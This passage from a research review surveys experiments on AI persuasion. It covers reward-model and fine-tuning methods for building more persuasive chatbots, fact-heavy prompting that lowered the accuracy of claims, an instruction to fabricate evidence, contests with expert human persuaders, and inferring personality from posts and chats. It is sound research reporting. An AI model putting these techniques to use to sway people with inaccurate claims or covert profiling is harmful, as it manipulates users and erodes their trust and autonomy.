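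When the chatbot had the readings, people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). The readings may have helped the model respond to each person, or the instructions may have made it argue differently with everyone. With the readings, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. A more assertive chatbot might persuade people better whether or not it interpreted their pulse correctly.

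In a preliminary test, four judges saw signs that the model's replies were adapted to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both emotion readings and instructions, and in 15.1% when it had only the instructions. The readings therefore changed what the model wrote, but nobody checked whether it had inferred people's emotions accurately. Giving the model the same instructions with another participant's readings would show whether accuracy matters.

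Wei and colleagues did not report effects on trust or on any decision, so their results are not comparable to those for investment rankings or the flood budget.

### Psychological data against demographic data

A short literature search in December 2026 found no experiment, in conversation or in writing, that directly tests Salvi and colleagues' suggestion about psychological attributes by comparing them with demographic facts or combining the two.

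In the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the successful version of the chatbot used demographic facts such as age, income and occupation, together with scores from a questionnaire on personal values, while the unsuccessful version used Big Five personality scores. But the model used the demographic facts and values to frame its arguments, and the Big Five scores only to choose a style of speaking. The result therefore cannot show that demographic data are more useful than personality data, or whether the values contributed anything.

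The null results described earlier do not fill this gap either. Hofer and colleagues added Big Five scores to details about people's situations, not to demographic facts, and Tappin and colleagues studied political videos without using a language model to write anything.

Rahman and colleagues' design could answer the question with a small change. The model could be told in every conversation to connect its arguments to the person, but be given demographic facts for one group, values or personality scores for another, and both for a third. For a fourth group, it could be given real demographic facts with someone else's psychological scores, to check that any gain came from accurate information. Personal context moved people towards the model's ranking by about 0.32 standard deviations. If adding psychological data to demographic data increased that effect by half, to about 0.48, the researchers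 would need about 600 people in each group to detect the increase reliably, rather than the 60 they had.

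## Prompts and training designed to make models more persuasive

Salvi and colleagues expected better prompts or fine-tuning, in addition to personal data, to make GPT-4 more persuasive. The largest test of both prompting and fine-tuning is the set of British experiments whose instructions included moral reframing. Hackenburg and colleagues released a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the final version that December as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025).

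The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, because many of the 42,357 people Hackenburg and colleagues recruited took part in more than one of the three experiments. Across the experiments, participants talked to 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. Some were open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Others were commercial models, which the researchers mostly had to use as they were. Within each experiment, the researchers randomly varied factors such as the model, its training, its instructions and whether it received personal data, so they could measure the benefit of each, all in percentage points of opinion change.

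### Two ways to train a persuader

Both training methods used conversations from the first experiment, for which the researchers knew how far each person's opinion had moved.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so the researchers needed examples of successful persuasion. They first discarded conversations with the weakest models, which had persuaded people less than a written message from GPT-4o did. For the remaining conversations, they predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and facts such as age and party. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. After setting some of these aside for checks, they used the other 9,270 to train two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

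The second method uses a reward model, which scores replies by how much each is likely to change the person's mind. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to do this on 56,283 conversations. They cut each conversation off at different points so that the reward model learned to predict the outcome of an unfinished conversation. It also learned to predict the person's next reply and how they would rate the conversation, which made it less likely to rely on quirks of the training data. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

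Fine-tuning changes the model that writes the replies. A reward model only chooses among that model's drafts, so it can also be used with commercial models.

### What the training added

The second experiment tested the two methods separately and together. The figures are percentage-point shifts in opinion compared with the control group.

| Training for persuasion | Small Llama | Large Llama |
|---|---|---|
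| None | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an average effect of 7.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning added only 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not statistically significant. Combining the methods had no extra benefit.

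Fine-tuning may have done so little partly because the examples were not very good. The published standard errors imply that people's final opinions varied by about 16 points around what their initial opinions would predict, far more than the differences between models. Many of the "successful" conversations may therefore have been with people who were easy to persuade or who answered carelessly the second time. A model that imitates those conversations learns little about persuasion. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes, so it had a better chance of finding what separated them.

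With the reward model, the small Llama was more persuasive than the large one without it, and about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people's opinions by 8.55 points in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the small model only wrote the candidate replies, and a version of GPT-4o chose among them, so the result doesn't show that a laptop could run the whole system. Building the reward model also took tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after.

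Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for an average gain of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) on top of 9.8 without it. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives a reward model less variety to choose from. They also expect a reward model to do better if it can choose between replies written under different instructions, which theirs could not do.

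The largest gain from training came from OpenAI's own work. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two are the same size and attribute the gap to differences in post-training, though they could not see what OpenAI had changed. They estimate that using ten times as much computation in a model's initial training adds 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). That estimate comes from models released by spring 2025, and the commercial models alone showed no reliable link between size and persuasion.

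### Telling models to use facts

Good instructions helped about as much as the reward model did. The table compares seven instructions with the basic one, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The last two columns cover the third experiment, which used only commercial models. A claim here is a statement that someone could fact-check.

| Instruction | Gain over basic, all experiments | Gain over basic, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
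|---|---|---|---|
| Offer facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mix strategies freely | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a debater | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Reframe morally | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then persuade | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

Models told to offer facts and evidence, especially facts likely to be new to the person, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models given the basic instruction. Other models were given descriptions of most of the strategies and told to switch to whichever seemed most persuasive. These models could fit their strategy to the person, but they moved opinions by about a point less than the models told to use facts.

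The instructions that did worst describe techniques that human campaigners have used with some success. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for people than for AI, for example because listeners find a machine less empathetic.

### How much information explains

The researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Using GPT-4o, they identified 466,769 such claims across all the persuasive conversations. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

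Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by 0.30 points for each additional claim (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. In a separate analysis of every combination of model, training, instruction and personal data, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion, and for 75% among commercial models.

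The researchers randomly assigned instructions rather than the number of claims, so the number of claims may not be what made some models more persuasive. In the third experiment, models told to show that other people agree made about 7.6 more claims than models with the basic instruction. If each claim added 0.30 points, they would have been 2.3 points more persuasive, but they were 0.9 points less persuasive. Claims about what other people think may be less convincing than claims about the policy itself.

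Information density also explains little of the reward model's success. With the open models, the reward model raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as choosing facts that answered the person's objection or stating the same facts more clearly. The number of claims doesn't measure relevance, since a statistic the person asked about counts the same as one they ignored.

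Experiments in which models were told not to use factual claims provide better evidence that facts matter. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), Lin and colleagues found that this instruction made models substantially less persuasive. Their main experiments involved more than 5,800 people during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Argyle, who also led the American experiments on customised messages, points out that people do not usually rely mainly on information to persuade each other.

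### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used another version of GPT-4o, with web search, to rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims were. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the two fact-checkers, who checked only messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The number of claims also rose, so people saw far more inaccurate ones. The March version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise, which works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

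Training showed a similar pattern. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning barely affected persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. The March version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

False claims could be persuasive because an invented statistic can be made to fit the argument. Or they could be a by-product of having to produce many facts, because the model runs out of ones it knows well. To test this, the researchers told the large Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It was no more persuasive than when told simply to use facts (−0.73 points, P = 0.157). However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by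 only 2.5 points. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

Both results favour the by-product explanation. If that explanation is right, a model that checked its facts might be just as persuasive, as long as it could find enough true claims, but the experiments did not include such a model. Argyle concludes, less reassuringly, that false claims were as persuasive as true ones, so people's own judgement did little to protect them.

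### Three ways to use personal data

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- In the first experiment, they added the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it to the model's instructions.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations of which about half included personal data, so that the models could learn to use it.
- In the second and third, they trained the reward model with personal data and let it see the data when choosing replies to some people.

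The later experiments also used nine facts about each person: age, gender, education, party, ideology, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion, and how important they considered the issue.

Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an average effect of 8.5. The 11 estimates behind the 0.43 figure ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Personalisation therefore seems to work, but the benefit is small. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points reliably would take about 21,700 people per group, even after adjusting for initial opinions, so it is not surprising that smaller experiments found no gain. The results of the 2024 experiment with voter data, for instance, were consistent with a gain of up to 0.8 points.

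The 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having personal data in advance, because people also told the other models about themselves as they talked.

The nine facts may have contributed very little. Pooling the published estimates gives a gain from personal data of 0.36 points in the first experiment, where models had only opinions and reasons, and 0.49 points across the other two, where they also had the nine facts. The difference of 0.13 points has an interval from about −0.3 to 0.5. The experiments also used different models, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the value of demographic and political data.

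Weak evidence suggests that training can help a model use personal data. Among the open models in the second experiment, personal data added about 0.9 points with the reward model and about 0.2 without it. But this difference could be due to chance (P of about 0.07), and in the third experiment personal data added less with the reward model (0.35 points) than without it (0.77).

None of the data came from a personality test or a moral questionnaire, so the result does not test whether using psychological attributes would make a model more persuasive. To increase persuasion as much as the instruction to use facts did, a psychological profile would have to add more than five times as much as people's opinions, reasons and nine other facts about them did combined.

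Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as support for theories in which people respond to the same message in similar ways. If those theories are right, tailoring messages to personality test results would add little too. But the models may have used the data badly. A person's written reasons are about as directly relevant to an argument as personal data can be, and a better persuader might have used them more effectively.

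The evidence supports the other half of Salvi and colleagues' suggestion much more strongly. Better instructions and training did make models more persuasive, but the models had no prior information about the people they were trying to persuade.

### Comparing the gains in points

According to the article's summary, training and prompting raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51% and 27% respectively". These are relative increases from different starting points. The 51% is the gain for the small Llama with the reward model, from 5.93 to 8.97 points, and the 27% is the gain from the instruction to use facts, from 8.34 to 10.60.

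The small Llama was the weakest model in the second experiment, which makes its relative gain look especially large. The same 3-point gain would be only a 29% improvement for a model that started at 10.5, as GPT-4.5 did in the third experiment. The table shows all the gains on the same scale.

| Change | Gain in points | Starting effect | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 instead of August 2024 version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.8 | 40% |
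| Reward model, small Llama | 3.04 | 5.9 | 51% |
| Reward model, both Llamas | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Instruction to use facts | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Ten times as much training computation (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (not significant) | 0.26 | 7.3 | 4% |

For someone who already uses a good commercial model, a reward model and personal data increase persuasiveness by about the same amount, and telling the model to use facts increases it several times as much as either. That instruction requires only a change to the prompt, while a reward model requires a large experiment and personal data require a survey or a database.

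The gains do not add up, because a method that helps a weak model may do little for a strong one. To estimate the effect of combining the methods, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of model, training, instruction and personal data. People in these conversations moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in these 500 conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

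These figures come from paid participants who had already agreed to chat. Most continued past two turns, although they could have stopped then without losing their fee. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot in everyday life.

### Training models to choose a strategy

The reward model learned to pick good replies without any labels for the replies' strategies. Other researchers have trained models to choose between named strategies, which could improve tailoring if different strategies work on different people. So far, they have mostly tested these models on other language models instead of people.

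*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 psychological strategies, including flattery, repetition and appeals to authority. One model tried to convince a second model, the listener, of a false claim, such as that Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). It succeeded if the listener gave the false answer. No strategy was best for every kind of fact, so the researchers trained three open models by preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of texts and makes it more likely to write the better one, in this case the text that had convinced the listener. The trained models used a wider range of strategies and generally succeeded more often than the originals.

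These models learned to fit their strategy to the claim rather than to the listener. The listeners had no profiles, and nothing in the training rewarded a model for treating one differently from another. The listeners were also models, and a model that gives a wrong answer after reading a persuasive text is a poor stand-in for a person who changes their mind. In Ju and colleagues' tests before this training, success rates dropped clearly when the researchers reworded the question they asked the listener.

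*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a model by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever scores well. A 3-billion-parameter model practised persuading a simulated listener, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. It became significantly more persuasive, though still less so than the most advanced models. The improvement carried over to two simulated listeners from other developers, so it did not depend only on the weaknesses of one model. However, language models are trained on much the same text, so an approach that works on three of them may still fail with people.

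*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* tested the persuasive effects of fine-tuning and preference optimisation in an experiment on 835 Americans. The researchers started with a small Llama that they had trained on text from conspiracy websites. They fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a public dataset, then used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments from the same dataset. In each pair, one argument had changed readers' opinions more than the other. Each participant read texts on ten political topics, all from the same source, and rated their agreement before and after each text.

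| Source of the texts | People | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after supervised fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Supervised fine-tuning increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations (P = 0.006). Preference optimisation added almost nothing, though the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to a third. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the dataset during fine-tuning.

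Fine-tuning may have worked here and not in the British experiments because the model had more room to improve. The British researchers started with models they had trained for ordinary conversation and instructed to persuade. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may argue badly about whether to keep the penny in circulation, one of the ten topics, so examples of decent arguments could help it a great deal.

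The GPT-4 result is another reason for caution. GPT-4's texts changed agreement no more than neutral ones did, although its generic messages clearly raised support in the voter-data experiment. Something about the texts or the way the researchers measured change may have hidden GPT-4's usual effect. The researchers also did not register their plan in advance.

This experiment came close to using the kind of data that Salvi and colleagues had in mind. Participants gave demographic facts, described a value important to them and explained why it mattered, and the models used all this to personalise their texts. But every model had the same information, and the neutral texts were not meant to persuade. The researchers therefore could not tell whether knowing people's values helped, or whether training had made the model any better at using them.

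## Expert knowledge and the contest with skilled human persuaders

The "specific domain expertise" that Salvi and colleagues expected to make GPT-4 more persuasive could mean knowledge of the subject, like an epidemiologist's knowledge of vaccines, or skill at persuading, like an experienced fundraiser's. A prompt can supply some of either by including facts the model lacks, such as last week's unemployment figures, or by describing a technique that worked in earlier research. But a capable model already knows a lot about most public issues and about persuasion, so a prompt often only affects which knowledge the model uses. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, models told to offer facts had to come up with their own. Telling a model that it is an expert also adds no information.

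The experiments below tested whether playing a role helps a model persuade, and whether models can beat people who persuade for a living or for sport. None of them compared a model given specialist material on a subject with the same model without it.

### GPT-4 in the role of a partisan

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, gave GPT-4 a partisan role rather than an expert one. They told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to choose arguments such a person would find persuasive, without revealing the party. Eight political consultants wrote competing messages of under 200 words. The study included 4,955 Americans, about half from each party. A control group read nothing, and the others each read messages on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged.

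This is demographic personalisation based on party alone. GPT-4's role either matched the reader's party or did not, and GPT-4 with no role wrote a generic message. The table shows differences in percentage points, and a positive number means the first kind of message was more persuasive.

| Comparison | Arguing for a proposition | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched role and mismatched role | 1.71 | 0.58 |
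| Matched role and no role | 1.23 | −1.28 |
| Matched role and consultants | 4.24 (significant) | 1.08 |
| No role and consultants | 3.01 (significant) | 2.35 (significant) |

Having GPT-4 play the reader's own side had no overall benefit over giving it no role. It did slightly better in one direction and slightly worse in the other, and neither difference was significant. The researchers had expected similarity and moral reframing to help. The role may have been too subtle, since readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. This may be partly because the researchers had banned open references to party, which had been persuasive in earlier research.

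All eight consultants were Democrats, which may have contributed to GPT-4's lead over them. On right-leaning messages, such as the claim that elections are rigged, GPT-4 with no role beat them by 3.4 to 6.3 points. On left-leaning messages, the differences were small and not significant. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their others, so they had not obviously made less effort, but they may be worse at arguing for things they oppose. GPT-4 seems to have matched them when they wrote for their own side. They also worked alone on an unfamiliar kind of text, whereas consultants may normally spend weeks on a message with colleagues.

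### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

Later experiments gave the human persuaders much more help. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

The first three experiments measured attitude change on ten British policy questions. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or a model, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, and a control group chatted with GPT-4o about something neutral. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were told to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments.

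The human persuaders came from four groups:

- 132 ordinary survey participants with no preparation
- 87 of the best performers from a three-week tournament, in which 1,154 people competed over four rounds
- 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers

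The debaters had the most help. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and practised on about five real participants. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week ahead. The best four persuaders in each group except the ordinary participants won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to AI.

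| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary participants but had only about two-thirds of AI's effect. The second comparison pools AI's results across the three experiments. In the debaters' experiment alone, AI's lead over them was larger, at 6.0 points.

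A few people could be much more persuasive than their group's average, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, because most persuaders had too few conversations for a precise result. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone could produce.

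The experimental setting limited some human skills. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so even debaters who had researched an issue for hours had to type out every argument, and they could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The persuaders were also strangers who communicated only by text, so the results may not apply to speech, or to a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

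### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

If AI won by using better techniques, debaters might be able to learn them. Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also look back at each of their conversations to see how much it had shifted the other person's view and what AI would have written at any point.

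The coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. AI still led them by 4.1 points. The debaters added about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5, compared with about 37 for the models.

The same experiment also limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the unrestricted models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

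This is strong evidence that AI's advantage depended on producing a lot of text quickly. The researchers changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated. Even at human speed, the models may be more persuasive than ordinary people, because the slowed models tied with coached champions, whose effect of 9.7 points was about twice that of ordinary participants.

The researchers think the extra text worked because it contained more information. Slowing the models reduced the number of claims they made from about 37 to 12 per conversation. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

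This explanation fits the comparison between the slowed models and the coached debaters less well. The models still made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but were no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the models should have kept some of their lead. The debaters may have chosen their claims better or said something else that worked.

More expert knowledge might not make a model more persuasive if it mainly makes the model's claims more accurate, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A specialist model could still be more persuasive because it knows more facts or has a good answer to an unusual objection.

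### What the models knew about their listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues describe giving the models a persuasion strategy but do not mention giving them personal data. The models were more persuasive than every group of experts when given this kind of generic instruction, which is the baseline for judging personalised prompts.

The researchers did collect data on people's demographic, political and psychological characteristics, but used it to check whether AI's lead held for different kinds of listener. The lead was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups, so it was not confined to a few personality types or political groups. Only two of the 14 characteristics they examined significantly changed its size. It was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with relatively high agreement, and it was slightly larger among people who knew less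 about the issue. Different people may still have responded to different arguments, since the models could change their arguments as they went.

The researchers suggest three reasons why making more claims might help. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a long list may make the case look strong, or more claims may raise the chance of including the argument a person is most receptive to. If the third reason is right, a model that can make 37 claims would depend less on a profile showing whether someone cares more about cost or fairness, because it can cover both.

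If so, personal data should be most useful to a model that can write only a little, like GPT-4 in the debates by Salvi and colleagues. Researchers could test this by giving profiles to some of the slowed models and some of the unrestricted ones. A larger benefit for the slowed models would support the idea.

In 71% of human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones and 6.0 points less persuasive than AI. The persuaders chose their own approaches, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment, but it gives no sign that appeals to values gave humans an overlooked advantage.

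### Donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, which tested behaviour, eighteen canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had performed best in the earlier experiments. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

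The prompt gave Claude persuasive expertise by telling it to explain what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that earlier research had found effective at getting people to act. But no group talked to Claude without this instruction, so the experiment does not show how much it helped.

Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The June 2026 version of the article described AI as "nearly 3x more effective", but the revised figures give a ratio of 3.2. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

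The ratio also compares increases rather than the total amounts raised. Suppose people who had a neutral conversation gave 30 pence. Those who talked to Claude would give 51.3 pence and those who talked to a canvasser 36.6. Claude would have raised 40% more money than the canvasser, even though its increase was about three times as large.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. Participants were giving away a bonus they had just received, rather than agreeing to monthly payments from their own bank accounts. Linch places more weight on how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the real world, and estimates that AI's persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate also covers building relationships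 and influencing large audiences, which these experiments did not test.

The effects also shrank greatly over time. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the attitude experiments who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

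### Why a meta-analysis found a tie

These results seem to contradict *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025), which found models and humans nearly tied. The interval around its average difference runs from −0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, AI's lead of 8.2 points over ordinary participants is about 0.4 standard deviations, far outside that range.

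The age of the models is part of the explanation. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost half of the 17,422 participants came from a single study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (2025). In one of its experiments, conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on 19,145 people in which newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Both studies compared chatbots with short videos, so format alone can't easily explain the change.

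Format probably matters too. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message, so a model gained nothing from replying quickly, and it usually had no more space than the human writer. In two more, from Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 had to keep its replies short. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis therefore gave models little chance to use the advantage that seems to have let them beat the debaters.

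The meta-analysis offers only weak evidence for these explanations. The model, format and topic did not significantly explain the variation between studies when each was tested separately. A combined analysis of all three explained 82% of it, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses this to explain the better results of newer models in live conversation. But the combined analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, so it could fit well by chance. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 after adjusting for format and topic, which is hard to believe and conflicts with the idea that newer models do better.

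With only seven studies, the average depends heavily on which ones qualified. It combines vaccination messages, propaganda, quizzes and political debates, and the models were compared with anything from paid survey participants to finished videos. An average near zero across such different contests is weak evidence of how a current model would do against a champion debater in a live conversation.

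Even in 2026, models do not always beat experts. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports that a language model won 51.2% of its Oxford-style debates against human experts and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. The five raters who judged each debate generally scored the model higher than humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and how convincing it was.

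## Inferring traits from text and using them outside the laboratory

Most experiments on psychological tailoring start with a completed questionnaire, which a real persuader rarely has. A campaign tailoring messages to personality would usually have to infer people's traits from their writing, then deliver the messages to them. Each step can reduce the benefit that tailoring has in an experiment.

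### How accurately models infer personality

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 Facebook posts from each of 1,000 adults who had also completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. They asked the models to rate the text on the Big Five without giving them any scored examples. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's own scores at 0.31 on average, ranging from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. GPT-4 came close to this accuracy with far fewer than 200 posts per person.

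Facebook friends had also rated 68 of these people, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the people's own ratings. Peters and Matz conclude that the models were as accurate as human observers. But the friends answered only ten questions, and with 68 people, the correlation for any one trait could easily be off by 0.2.

Newer models have not clearly done better with Facebook posts. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the personalities of 1,214 Italians from two years of posts. Even after the researchers averaged many ratings from both models, the correlations with people's own scores ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The two models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.58 to 0.83), so the models seem to produce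 similar ratings that often differ from how people see themselves. The questionnaire was also a rough measure, with only two questions per trait.

These correlations control for age and sex. They are therefore evidence that posts reveal something about personality that those two demographic facts do not.

A chatbot can infer personality more accurately by asking questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the average correlation was 0.44 when a GPT-4 chatbot was told to draw out information about personality, but 0.22 in more natural conversation. A persuader who wants the higher accuracy has to spend part of the conversation on questions that may seem odd or intrusive.

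People's existing chats are another source. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users and trained a small language model to classify each trait into one of three levels. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 61%, with better results for longer histories. Random guessing among three levels would be right 33% of the time, but always choosing the most common level would do better if some levels are more common than others. The researchers give the example of a 44% improvement over the baseline for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were 40%, this would mean an accuracy of about 58%. The model beat chance for only some combinations of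 trait and topic.

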